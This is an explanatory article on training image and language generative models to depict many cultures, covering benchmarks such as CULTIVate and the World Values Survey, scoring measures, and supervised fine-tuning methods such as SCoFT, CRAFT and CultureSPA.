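# Training generative models to represent many cultures: supervised fine-tuning, adversarial debiasing and reinforcement learning

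## What it means for a generative model to represent a culture, and how it is measured

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images or text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Such models depict some cultures well and others with errors or stereotypes. *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image generator that, when asked for a handshake in Iran, may put a mosque in the background although the prompt didn't mention religion. Researchers try to correct such faults by training the models further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce chosen examples, such as captioned photographs from one country. In adversarial debiasing, a second network learns to predict a group label, such as ethnicity, from the model's outputs or internal representations, and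 the model is trained to make that prediction harder. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs are scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. All three methods require some idea of what a good result is, but "representing a culture" can refer to several different results, and a model can achieve one without the others.

### How the models produce images and text

Most recent image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. To train one, engineers mix a captioned picture with random noise and have a neural network estimate the noise from the mixture and the caption. The mixture is √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise, with a between 1 (a clean picture) and 0 (noise alone), and training reduces the squared difference between the estimated and actual noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of it according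 to the network's estimate, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Malakouti and colleagues use 30 such steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and an autoencoder compresses pictures to a smaller grid, where the denoising takes place, and expands the result at the end.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training raises the probability of whichever token came next in a very large collection of writing. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely token, so a model that gives "agree"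 a probability of 0.6 will answer "agree" every time.

Both kinds of training average the error over all the examples, so a culture that appears in one caption out of ten thousand has very little influence on the result. The examples come largely from the web, and *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) describes that material as strongly skewed towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the skew through the components of an image generator. If the text encoder associates "doctor" mostly with men, the skew is present before denoising begins. The autoencoder preserves the features that dominate its training images and may lose others, such as particular skin tones or the details of a cultural artefact, which no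 later step can restore.

The denoising network can also exaggerate imbalances in its training data. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues cite, the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training set. They attribute such amplification to the training objective, but this explanation is probably incomplete, since a network with the lowest possible training error would reproduce the 25%. Classifier-free guidance may also contribute. This standard setting pushes each picture harder towards the prompt and so, in practice, towards its most typical rendering.

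### Faithfulness, coverage and spread

Cultural faithfulness means depicting the culture named in a prompt correctly, without invented or exaggerated elements. A model can do this every time for "a handshake in Iran" and still never show an Iranian handshake when the prompt is just "a handshake". *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) examined prompts that name no country, using five image models. It grouped their pictures by visual similarity and compared how the groups were distributed for each country. Pictures from prompts with no country were closest to pictures of the United States, with a proximity of 0.892, which is slightly closer than China to Korea (0.888) or Kenya to Nigeria (0.864).

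The prompt "a wedding" needs a different measure, coverage, meaning how many of the relevant groups or variants appear across a set of outputs for one prompt. Twelve pictures of weddings in twelve countries would score very well on coverage even if all twelve were caricatures. Some systems increase variety by quietly adding a nationality or ethnicity to the prompt, which can introduce other biases. Language models have the same problem with open questions. For *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (2025), researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o about food, clothing, festivals and similar topics without naming a country, and measured the fraction of answers that mentioned artefacts from each of 29 countries. Mentioning a festival counts towards this measure whether or not the answer describes the festival correctly.

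The third goal is to match the spread of opinion within a population. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave language models short descriptions of real survey respondents and had the models predict each person's answers. One question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. A model that Ziaei had fine-tuned on survey data predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, in eleven countries. Each prediction is a sensible guess on its own, because 1 is the most common human answer overall, but the Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. The uniform prediction therefore misrepresents what Kenyans told the interviewers, even though 1 may well be the answer one wants from a chatbot when a user asks for its own opinion.

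A model can also match a population's overall answers while attributing them to the wrong groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups still gets the correct overall result of 50%, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points. Even a model that reproduces all Kenyan opinions in the correct proportions might describe a Kenyan wedding badly.

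Wu and Bodhwani make a similar three-way distinction for language models, using the hypothetical question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model may set out the positions that people hold (Overton pluralism), argue coherently from a stated priority such as access for people with limited mobility (steerable pluralism), or reproduce the share of the public that holds each position, say 50%, 30% and 20% (distributional pluralism). These correspond only loosely to coverage, faithfulness and spread, but the same warning applies. If an answer lists all three positions without their shares, readers could assume that they are equally popular.

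### Equal shares, population shares, equal quality

Coverage does not specify how often each group should appear. Smith and colleagues find three kinds of target in the literature on image generators. Under equal shares, or demographic parity, each of D groups appears in 1/D of the outputs. Under proportional representation, the outputs mirror some real population, such as a census or a country's workforce. Under performance parity, the model should do equally well for every group, however often each appears.

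These targets can differ widely. Suppose the prompt is again "a wedding" and the relevant groups are the sixteen countries in CULTIVate, a set of test prompts about social activities. Equal shares would give Nepal one picture in sixteen. Population shares would give it fewer than one in a hundred, with about three-fifths going to India and China together. An illustrator of a children's atlas might reasonably prefer equal shares, and a social scientist simulating a survey might prefer population shares, so designers have to justify their method's target distribution, the mix it tries to make the model produce. Image generators have done poorly at matching real-world shares. Smith and colleagues cite an audit in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce statistics.

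A developer can achieve equal quality by making the better-served groups worse off, so equality means little unless the level of quality is reported too. Smith and colleagues also complain that most studies, whatever their target, measure the distance to it without stating how close is close enough. They call this target fairness, and contrast it with threshold fairness, which adds a tolerance band or a cut-off. Judging whether a small gap between two groups matters requires both such a rule and an estimate of the statistical noise.

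### Scoring images: CULTIVate, FAITH and the Fairness Score

Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka built the CULTIVate benchmark because earlier tests of image generators dealt mostly with objects such as landmarks, dishes and clothing. It covers 576 activities in nine categories: dances, games, religious practices, greetings, celebrations, eating, concerts, weddings and funerals. Five of its 16 countries are in the Global North (the United States, Spain, Italy, Germany and France) and eleven are in the Global South (Iran, Turkey, China, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Nepal, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico). The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the activities from Wikipedia and from Cultural Atlas, a reference site on customs and etiquette. Each prompt has the form "A photorealistic photo of {activity} in {country}". Because every prompt names a country, the benchmark tests faithfulness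 but not how models respond when no country is named.

Each prompt has two kinds of reference, written descriptions and pictures. Language models wrote up to ten short descriptions for each of five aspects of the scene: background, attire, objects, actions and spatial layout. The researchers also collected about 12,000 pictures through Google searches in English and in a language of the country. For each prompt, they kept the five pictures that an image-text model rated as the best match, about 3,000 in all. Both steps rely on models that have the same skew the benchmark is meant to detect. However, checks by people from the countries concerned are fairly reassuring. Annotators marked 90% of the descriptions as correct, and only 26 of 378 reported that something was missing.

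The summary score, FAITH, combines three quantities. Alignment (ALIGN) is the presence of the elements that belong in the scene, hallucination (HAL) the presence of elements that do not, and exaggeration (EXAG) the overstatement of stereotypical ones. In the version that Malakouti and colleagues use in the cultural-vectors paper, GPT-4o rates each from 1 to 5, and

FAITH = (ALIGN + (6 − HAL) + (6 − EXAG)) / 3.

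Hallucination and exaggeration are faults, so subtracting their ratings from 6 makes a higher number better for all three measures. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older public image generator, had average ratings of 3.44 for alignment, 1.92 for hallucination and 2.28 for exaggeration on CULTIVate. Its overall score is therefore (3.44 + 4.08 + 3.72) / 3, or 3.75.

Because FAITH is an average, very different pictures can get the same score. A picture with every correct element, no wrong ones and the worst possible exaggeration (5, 1 and 5) scores 3.67, as does a bland picture with few of the right elements, a few wrong ones and no exaggeration (2, 2 and 1). Reports of a rise in FAITH should therefore include its three component scores, especially since automatic ratings agree only partly with human ratings.

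The original FAITH, introduced in *Culture in Action*, is the mean of ALIGN, 1 − HAL and 1 − EXAG. It runs from 0 to 1, and its values are not comparable with those of later versions. In that paper, ALIGN is the fraction of reference descriptions that have a match in the picture, and HAL is the fraction of the picture's elements that have no match among the references. EXAG measures how much more strongly the picture resembles a list of stereotypes than real photographs do. Qwen-Image, a public generator, scores 0.60 for the Global North and 0.55 for the Global South. None of the six generators tested reached equal quality by this measure, as each scored 0.04 or 0.05 lower for the Global South.

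For equal shares, a common measure is the Fairness Score. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, define it as

F = 1 − Σ|p − 1/D| / (2(1 − 1/D)),

where D is the number of groups, p is the share of one group in the outputs, and the sum runs over all the groups. With five groups, equal shares would be 0.2 each. If one group has 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, the deviations are 0.4 and four times 0.1, which add up to 0.8. The divisor is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so F is 0.5. Perfectly equal shares give 1, and a single group taking everything gives 0.

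The shares come from a classifier that sorts pictures into groups by appearance, and the score depends heavily on which classifier is used. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with five categories of perceived race and 200 prompts naming occupations, Onoda and colleagues obtained scores of 0.29, 0.42 and 0.49 from three different classifiers. The shares are also pooled over all the prompts, so a generator could score a perfect 1 with no variety for any single prompt. With five occupations and five groups, for example, it could always draw nurses from one group, judges from another, and each remaining occupation from a different group.

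Coverage of a prompt also depends on the number of pictures. If a group has probability q of appearing in each picture, it appears at least once among M independent pictures with probability 1 − (1 − q)^M. For M = 12, that is about 11% at q = 0.01 and 72% at q = 0.1. If one group has a share of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each, four pictures will show 2.4 of the five groups on average. Equal shares raise that only to 3.0. Small sets of pictures miss groups even when the generator is perfectly balanced, so Onoda and colleagues report the pooled shares and the coverage of finite batches separately.

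### Scoring answers: the World Values Survey and two measures of spread

The usual reference for opinions is the World Values Survey, a programme of national surveys that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981. *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set WVS7v6.0.0* (Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues) gives the rules for the seventh round. Each country draws a representative sample of its adult residents, whatever their citizenship. The effective sample size is 1,200, or 1,000 for countries with fewer than two million people and at least 1,500 for very large and diverse ones. National teams translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by 15% or more of the population. The round closed in April 2024, after India and Uzbekistan were added. Together with a sister survey in Europe, the round contains more than 156,000 interviews from 92 countries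 and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The eighth round began in January 2024.

Two measures compare a model's answers with such data. Wasserstein-1 distance is the average number of steps along the scale by which one would have to move answers, in the most economical way, to turn one distribution into the other; 0 means that they coincide. Dispersion retention is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human group. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means that half the spread is left (and a quarter of the variance). Suppose that people answer a question on a four-point scale in the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10, which gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1:

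| Answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Wasserstein-1 | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Model always answers 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model always answers 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Model reverses the shares | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.0 | 1 |
| Right shares, wrong people | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0 | 1 |

The reversed answers have exactly the right spread, but they are as far from the human answers as those of a model that never varies. A model that always answers 2 is closer to the human answers than either, even though its answers have no spread. The last row is perfect on both measures but may be wrong about every individual, which only a person-by-person comparison would reveal.

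That comparison is also misleading. In Ziaei's data, giving the most common answer for each country and question matches 63.2% of individual answers, more than any of the sixteen models in the study, yet its dispersion retention is zero. Averaging can also hide errors. Ziaei computes dispersion retention for each pair of country and question and then takes the mean, so a pair at 1.5 and another at 0.5 would average to an apparently perfect 1.

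Differences between societies need to be measured separately, because a model could reproduce the variety within every country and still make the countries too alike. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that, after a correction for sampling noise, four language models' estimates varied between societies only 47% to 54% as much as the survey's figures did. *Population Fidelity* (2026) argues for similar reasons against relying on a single correlation or distance. It sets out several conditions that simulated answers must meet, paying particular attention to how social groups differ in their answers to the same question.

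The human survey data used for comparison are uncertain too. With 1,200 respondents, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points; for a subgroup of 60, it is about 13. Speakers of smaller languages may have to answer in a second language or not take part. Survey methods also vary between countries. Dutch respondents filled in the questionnaire online, while in most countries, including Kenya, an interviewer asked the questions. Wu and Bodhwani caution that effects of translation and survey method can be mistaken for differences of opinion, which seems a particular risk with a question about beating one's wife.

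### The country as a stand-in for the culture

CULTIVate and the World Values Survey both divide cultures by country, and most of the training methods do the same, largely because the data come in that form. The cultural-vectors paper lists this among its limitations, since a country label does not capture the diversity within it. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) argues more broadly that questionnaires on national values and quizzes on local trivia are useful but give only a partial view of a culture.

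*Common to Whom?* (2026) surveyed people in five regions of India about everyday customs, and only 39.4% of the questions drew the same answer in all five. On the other three-fifths, a model that gives a single answer for all of India would miss regional differences. The study notes that people within a region may also differ by religion, caste, gender and whether they live in a city or a village.

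Models can associate the label "Indian" with some parts of India more than others. *IndicFairFace* (2026) tested several image-text models, of the kind that image generators use to process prompts, by having them pick the 500 most "Indian" faces from a collection balanced across the country. About 45 to 50% of the faces picked came from Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Gujarat, while very few came from the north-east, the Himalayan states and the islands. Those five are 14% of India's 36 states and territories but hold about a third of its people, so the size of the distortion depends on whether the target is equal shares for each state and territory or shares in proportion to population. A benchmark that checks only whether a face looks Indian would miss the distortion by either standard.

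Coverage also matters within each country. A family in Iran may eat at home at a table or on the floor around a *sofreh*, a cloth spread for the meal, and *Culture in Action* counts both as correct. A generator that draws the *sofreh* every time can earn a high FAITH score on each picture and still leave out a large part of Iranian life. Some cultures also cross borders. Kurdish customs belong to both Iran and Turkey, and a test with one entry per country has no entry for them. Finer categories would help, but each would have less data. If a national sample of 1,200 people is divided equally among five regions, each region has 240, and the margin of error on a share near 50% grows from about 3 percentage points to more than 6.

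## Supervised fine-tuning on cultural examples

Supervised fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on examples of a culture it depicts badly. A team decides what the examples should cover, such as food, clothing and festivals, and collects pictures or texts, ideally with people who know the culture. Someone then writes a caption for each picture, or a question for each answer, so the model learns which request goes with which result. The training works the same way as before, but on a few hundred to a few hundred thousand examples instead of billions.

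### Training losses and LoRA

A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For an image generator, engineers reuse the noise-prediction loss from its original training, the squared error in the network's estimate of the added noise:

L = w(t) ‖ε − ε_θ(z, c, t)‖²

Here ε is the noise added to the picture, ε_θ(z, c, t) is the network's estimate of that noise from the noisy picture z, the caption c and the noise level t, and w(t) is the weight given to each noise level. The caption improves the estimate only if the network has learned what the things it mentions look like. For example, a network that has learned the shape and colours of a *hanbok*, a traditional Korean dress, can estimate the noise more accurately when the caption mentions one.

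For each token in the example answer, a language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and these losses are added up. If the answer is "agree" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.8 lowers the loss to about 0.22. Developers usually leave the question's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

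When people disagree about an answer, the choice of training examples determines whether the model learns that disagreement. Suppose three of five annotators choose option A and two choose B. If the training data include all five answers, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. If the developers keep only the majority answer, the loss is lowest when A has a probability of 1, so a perfectly trained model would always choose A. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains on the most common answer in each demographic group, so the model doesn't learn how answers vary within a group.

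Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. A weight matrix W becomes W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, r (the rank) is their shorter side and α is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W contains 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Training fewer numbers saves memory and lets developers keep one small file per culture and switch between them.

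### SCoFT and its 150 to 200 pictures per culture

In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) asked whether a small set of pictures chosen by people from a culture could correct Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on billions of pictures, too many to check realistically. To build their dataset, the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB), they recruited at least five people each for China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria. Each person had lived in the country for at least five years and contributed 20 to 30 pictures with handwritten captions, using their own photographs or pictures they found on Google. The pictures fall into nine categories, from architecture to utensils, and cover both traditional and modern life.

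The paper reports 150 to 200 pictures per culture, but its detailed count ranges from 134 for Mexico to 189 for China. Some subjects have very few pictures, such as India's religions and festivals, which have eight in total.

Plain fine-tuning overfits such a small set. Training ran for 3,000 steps with one picture per step, so each picture came up roughly 16 to 22 times. The captions are also very specific. One describes two women in cheongsams at a table, one of them with a fan. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to memorize the photograph that goes with that caption, and the model then produces near-copies of it without having learned much about cheongsams. LoRA didn't prevent this in Liu and colleagues' tests.

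Their first remedy is a memorisation loss. An automatic captioning program writes plainer captions for the same photographs, and the extra loss penalises the network if its noise estimate for the detailed caption differs from its average estimate for the plain ones. On one measure, the similarity between generated pictures and the training photographs with the same caption fell from 0.591 to 0.550. The variety among pictures generated from new captions rose from 0.317 to 0.379. Both changes are modest improvements.

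The method's name, Self-Contrastive Fine-Tuning, comes from another loss, which uses the pretrained model's own pictures as negative examples. For each photograph, the unmodified Stable Diffusion generates five pictures from a plain caption plus a phrase such as "in Korea". A depth map of the photograph guides the generation, so that poses and layout stay the same and the remaining differences mostly concern how the model imagines Korea. The program then adds noise to the photograph and has the model in training restore it over 20 denoising steps. The loss compares the result x̂ with the photograph x⁺ and a negative example x⁻:

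L = max(d(x̂, x⁺) − λ d(x̂, x⁻) + m, 0)

The distance d uses features that another neural network extracts from the pictures, so it reflects differences in objects and shapes more than in individual pixels. λ is a weight and m is a margin. With λ = 1 and m = 0.2, a result at distance 0.5 from the photograph and 0.4 from the negative example has a loss of 0.3. If the distances change to 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is zero and this example no longer changes the model. The method doesn't require a list of the pretrained model's stereotypes. Because the pretrained model also gets some things right, a filter discards negative examples that look too much like the photograph.

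Tracking how every weight affects all 20 denoising steps would take too much memory, so Liu and colleagues track only one step. Choosing the first step gave the best results, and they infer that cultural content takes shape early in denoising and visual polish comes later. Training takes about two and a half hours per culture on a single graphics processor.

To evaluate the method, they recruited 51 people with at least five years of experience of one of the five cultures. For each prompt, participants saw four pictures in random order, one from Stable Diffusion and three from fine-tuned versions with a growing number of losses. They ranked the pictures from 1 (best) to 4 on four questions. The average ranks, from 766 image comparisons, were:

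| Version | Matches description | Represents culture | Least stereotypical | Least offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Fine-tuned with memorisation loss | 2.57 | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| Perceptual loss added | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| Contrastive loss added | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

The perceptual loss in the third row pulls the result towards the photograph without using negative examples. In head-to-head comparisons, participants found the first fine-tuned version less offensive than Stable Diffusion 63% of the time, and the full version less offensive than the one without negative examples 62% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the effect is clear but far from uniform. The study did not test plain fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the first improvement came from the photographs and how much from the memorisation loss.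 Since the four columns are almost identical, participants may have ranked the pictures by general preference instead of judging four separate qualities.

Participants ranked the full version much higher than Stable Diffusion on how well its images fit their prompts, but CLIP, an image-text model that researchers often use to check this, scored it slightly lower (0.799 against 0.813). Liu and colleagues conclude that CLIP is a poor measure of cultural competence because it was trained on the same kind of web data as Stable Diffusion.

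SCoFT mainly improves faithfulness. It treats varied output for prompts that don't name a country as a separate goal, and offers only example pictures as evidence for it.

### Larger collections of Chinese, Arabic and Russian images

Other teams relied on more data instead of additional losses. In *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues started with 143 million Chinese image-caption pairs from the web and machine-translated the captions into English. They kept the 300,000 pairs whose translations best matched the original caption, the image and the objects detected in it. Five native Chinese speakers then rated the output for 500 difficult prompts about Chinese scenes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 3.61 for cultural appropriateness, and the version fine-tuned on the selected pairs scored 4.71. Fine-tuning on 300,000 random pairs raised the score to 4.22,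 so unfiltered Chinese data accounted for more than half of the gain. Ratings for visual appeal also rose, from 3.06 to 3.92, so some of the improvement in cultural appropriateness may reflect better pictures.

*Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic AI models built for use in Qatar, controls its training data more closely. Its developers wrote more than 23,000 search terms with the help of AI and limited the number of pictures per term so that popular subjects wouldn't crowd out rarer ones. They downloaded over two million pictures, kept about 480,000, and used them to fine-tune FLUX.1-schnell, a public image generator. A language model wrote about ten captions for each picture, which should make it harder for the generator to tie a single caption to a single photograph, the problem SCoFT's memorisation loss addresses.

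In *CRAFT*, Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues (2025) adapted Kandinsky 3.1, an image generator from the Russian company Sber, to Russian and Soviet culture. They chose 17 categories, such as literature, holidays and national cuisine, and listed about 8,000 entities, including the samovar, the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin and the VAZ-2101 car. They then searched the web in Russian for pictures of each entity. Training on the raw results worked badly, so people checked the pictures by hand and removed any that were blurred, watermarked or not recognisably linked to Russian culture.

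They then tried a captioning model, LLaVA-NeXT. It described a still from a children's cartoon as a pig drawn in a simple style, while a human captioner named the cartoon and its characters. It also mistook a *kokoshnik*, a traditional headdress, for part of a historical or fantasy costume. People took 5.23 minutes on average to correct a machine caption and 4.52 minutes to write one from scratch, so the team used only human captions. At 4.52 minutes each, captions for the roughly 200,000 pictures in the final set would take about 15,000 hours to write, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. A second group of people then reviewed every caption.

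For narrower subjects, researchers can first teach the captioning model the missing vocabulary. *Multimodal Conditioning of Fine-Tuned Stable Diffusion XL for Controllable and Culturally Faithful Ulos Motif Generation* (2026) fine-tunes a captioning model of the same family on 431 described motifs from *ulos*, a woven cloth from Indonesia.

Vasilev and colleagues duplicated their dataset 50 times and trained for 500,000 steps on 416 processors. Twelve people then compared pictures for 120 prompts about Russian culture, judging how well they fitted the prompt and how good they looked. They clearly preferred the fine-tuned Kandinsky 3.1 to Kandinsky 2.2, Midjourney 5.2, Stable Diffusion XL and the Russian generator YaART, and rated it about equal to DALL-E 3. But these are all different models, and the evaluation did not include the original Kandinsky 3.1. The paper compares Kandinsky 3.1 before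 and after fine-tuning only in a handful of example pictures, so its evidence that the cultural data caused the improvement is weaker than SCoFT's.

The model still drew entities with few good pictures, such as characters from old films, poorly. It also drew cosmonauts with American flags, which the team thinks is because they had translated all the captions into English, and the Russian word for cosmonaut often became "astronaut". The filtering rules also allowed elements of other post-Soviet cultures. Unless the captions identify the culture, a model could learn to present Georgian or Uzbek objects as Russian.

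### Survey answers as training text

Surveys are a convenient source of examples for language models. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) paired 50 questions from the World Values Survey with the answers of nine cultures, defined by language. The Arabic answers, for instance, are averages for Jordan and Iraq. Fifty examples are too few for reliable training, so more were made by rewording the questions and keeping the answers. GPT-4 rewrote each question with a different sentence structure, a filter removed versions whose meaning had changed too much, and the program then replaced words with synonyms. Five sentence patterns with two variants each turned the 50 questions into 500 new ones.

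People who compared 100 of these rewordings with the originals rated their similarity at 4.6 out of 5. However, the filter missed an error in one of the paper's examples, which changes making one's parents proud into bringing "vanity" to them.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 in this way cost about six dollars per culture. Li and colleagues tested the models on 59 datasets in the nine languages, mostly for detecting hate speech, offensive language and similar content. The culture-specific models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 on average. Results were best for English, Chinese and Spanish, and there was no obvious gain for Korean. Training on 1,000 rewordings gave worse results than training on 500, probably because the model had started to overfit.

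It is surprising that fine-tuning on 50 questions about values helps a model recognise insults in Turkish or Bengali. Li and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 often declined to judge a sentence without more context, while the fine-tuned models gave clear answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from answering more often, which has little to do with culture. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on World Values Survey answers alone can make a model portray different cultures as more alike and interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding short stories about social situations made the adapted models more distinct from one another.

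*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) introduces CultureSPA, a method that fine-tunes a language model on its own answers instead of human ones. Starting from 260 survey questions, Llama-3-8B wrote about 13,000 new ones. It answered each question once without any cultural context and once as a person from each of 18 countries. Xu and colleagues kept only the country-specific answers that differed from the one given without context, 62,127 of about 231,000. They then fine-tuned the same model on these answers with LoRA.

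They measured how close the model's answers came to the majority answers in each country, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. When the prompt named the country, fine-tuning raised the average score from 66.22 to 67.29. Kenya and Nigeria gained more than two points each, while Ethiopia lost about one and a half. Adding five similar survey questions with the country's real answers to the prompt raised the original model's score to 67.66 and the fine-tuned model's to 69.11. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell slightly after fine-tuning, from 79.3% to 77.9%.

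The selection of answers mattered. When the researchers trained on answers that had not changed, the model moved closer to countries such as Canada and Britain and further from those in Asia and Africa. Randomly selected answers gave results in between. CultureSPA adds no outside information, so it can only draw on what the model already associates with a country. If Llama-3 associates Ethiopians with something false, its answers will change when the prompt mentions Ethiopia, and the filter will keep them. The drop for Ethiopia is consistent with this explanation, although the researchers did not test it.

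### One model for three countries

The 2026 PlurVA-LLM competition required a single system to judge value questions from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a version of LoRA that stores each frozen weight in four bits. They expanded 790 labelled questions from China, 366 from Indonesia and 203 from Sri Lanka into 11,056 training examples.

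Language models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the options in the Chinese and Indonesian questions appear in four different orders. Each Indonesian question also comes with the votes of five citizens. Training on the majority vote gave an accuracy of 0.651, and training on all five votes raised it to 0.689, or 0.715 with the reordered options. The system still gives one answer per question, and accuracy doesn't measure whether its probabilities match the split among the five citizens. For Sri Lanka, where people had judged two statements per question, the researchers had the model judge each statement separately. They also added 85 questions they had adapted from a school-knowledge test in Sinhala, their native language.

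| Version | China | Indonesia | Sri Lanka | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.500 | 0.662 | 0.756 | 0.639 |
| Separate LoRA weights per country | 0.788 | 0.687 | 0.834 | 0.770 |
| Shared LoRA weights | 0.785 | 0.715 | 0.890 | 0.796 |
| Shared weights, adjusted thresholds | 0.785 | 0.715 | 0.916 | 0.805 |

The first row probably comes from a different and much smaller test, so the large rise from 0.639 to 0.805 may not be a fair comparison. The first row's figures are exact fractions with denominators of 158, 74 and 41, about a fifth of the labelled questions from each country, whereas the competition's test set has 5,475 questions. With 41 questions, the margin of error for Sri Lanka is about 13 percentage points. Chance could explain the gain for Indonesia, but the gain for China is too large for that.

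The last improvement came from adjusting the decision thresholds, not from training. The model accepted the second Sri Lankan statement too readily, so Kotalawala and Jayatilleke raised the probability required for a "yes" from 0.5 to 0.92. When the model rejected the second statement, they also lowered the threshold for the first to 0.16. This rule depends on the order of the statements, so it may not work for other questions. Training the model to explain its answers lowered its average score slightly, to 0.759, compared with 0.776 for answers alone.

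Shared weights did better than separate ones here, but only part of the Sri Lankan gain came from sharing. Sharing raised the figure from 0.834 to 0.873, and the 85 additional questions account for the rest of the increase. Xu and colleagues also got better results from one model for all 18 countries (67.29) than from separate models (66.75). In Li and colleagues' tests, however, the combined model gained only about half as much as the culture-specific ones, which they attribute to interference between the cultures' data. Because the studies used such different tests and amounts of data, it remains unclear when sharing helps.

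### Missing knowledge and the work of supplying it

*Fanar 2.0* distinguishes between knowledge and preference. A generator trained on hardly any pictures of the Museum of Islamic Art in Doha cannot draw it, and changing the prompt will not fully fix this. A generator that can draw a woman in a hijab but rarely does so unless the prompt specifies one has a problem of preference. Supervised fine-tuning is best suited to missing knowledge, because every example links a name to an appearance. In the Chinese study, for instance, the rating for whether the requested objects were present rose from 3.66 to 4.74.

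Many apparent gaps in a model's cultural knowledge may instead reflect which outputs it favors by default. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) reports that image generators often contain cultural knowledge that they don't use without explicit cues, and that adjusting a few neurons made pictures more culturally accurate with little effect on general quality or variety. Developers can save a lot of work by first checking whether a more detailed prompt produces the right picture.

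If the model doesn't already know a culture, someone has to supply the knowledge. A handful of people per culture can build a dataset the size of CCUB, but it will have only a few pictures of each subject. Large collections are harder to get for the cultures that need them most. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) notes that the approach behind Japanese Stable Diffusion, which relied on a large Japanese dataset, is difficult to repeat for cultures with few resources. Malakouti and colleagues replace photographs with synthetic images, but the model that makes the images has to know the culture already. A model that writes captions has to know it too. In the Russian project, automatic captions failed on the names and titles that the generator was supposed to learn.

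## What fine-tuning costs outside its training examples

Fine-tuning an image generator on Iranian scenes can improve its pictures of Iran but make its pictures of the United States much worse. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the training examples, regardless of how this affects other prompts. Even SCoFT's penalty for memorising photographs applies only to the photographs in its training set.

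### How a change for one culture reaches others

Each training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, a list of numbers that gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Suppose g_A is the gradient for examples from culture A, g_B is the gradient for culture B, and η is the step size. A step taken for A alone changes B's loss by about

ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, B benefits too. If it is negative, B's loss rises. For a network with two weights, let g_A = (3, 1), g_B = (1, −4) and η = 0.01. A's loss then falls by about 0.10 and B's rises by about 0.01. Because the training data contain no examples from B, nothing in the procedure detects the rise.

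Over many steps, fine-tuning can lead to catastrophic forgetting. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes this as a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks when a model fits new data by overwriting weights used for those tasks.

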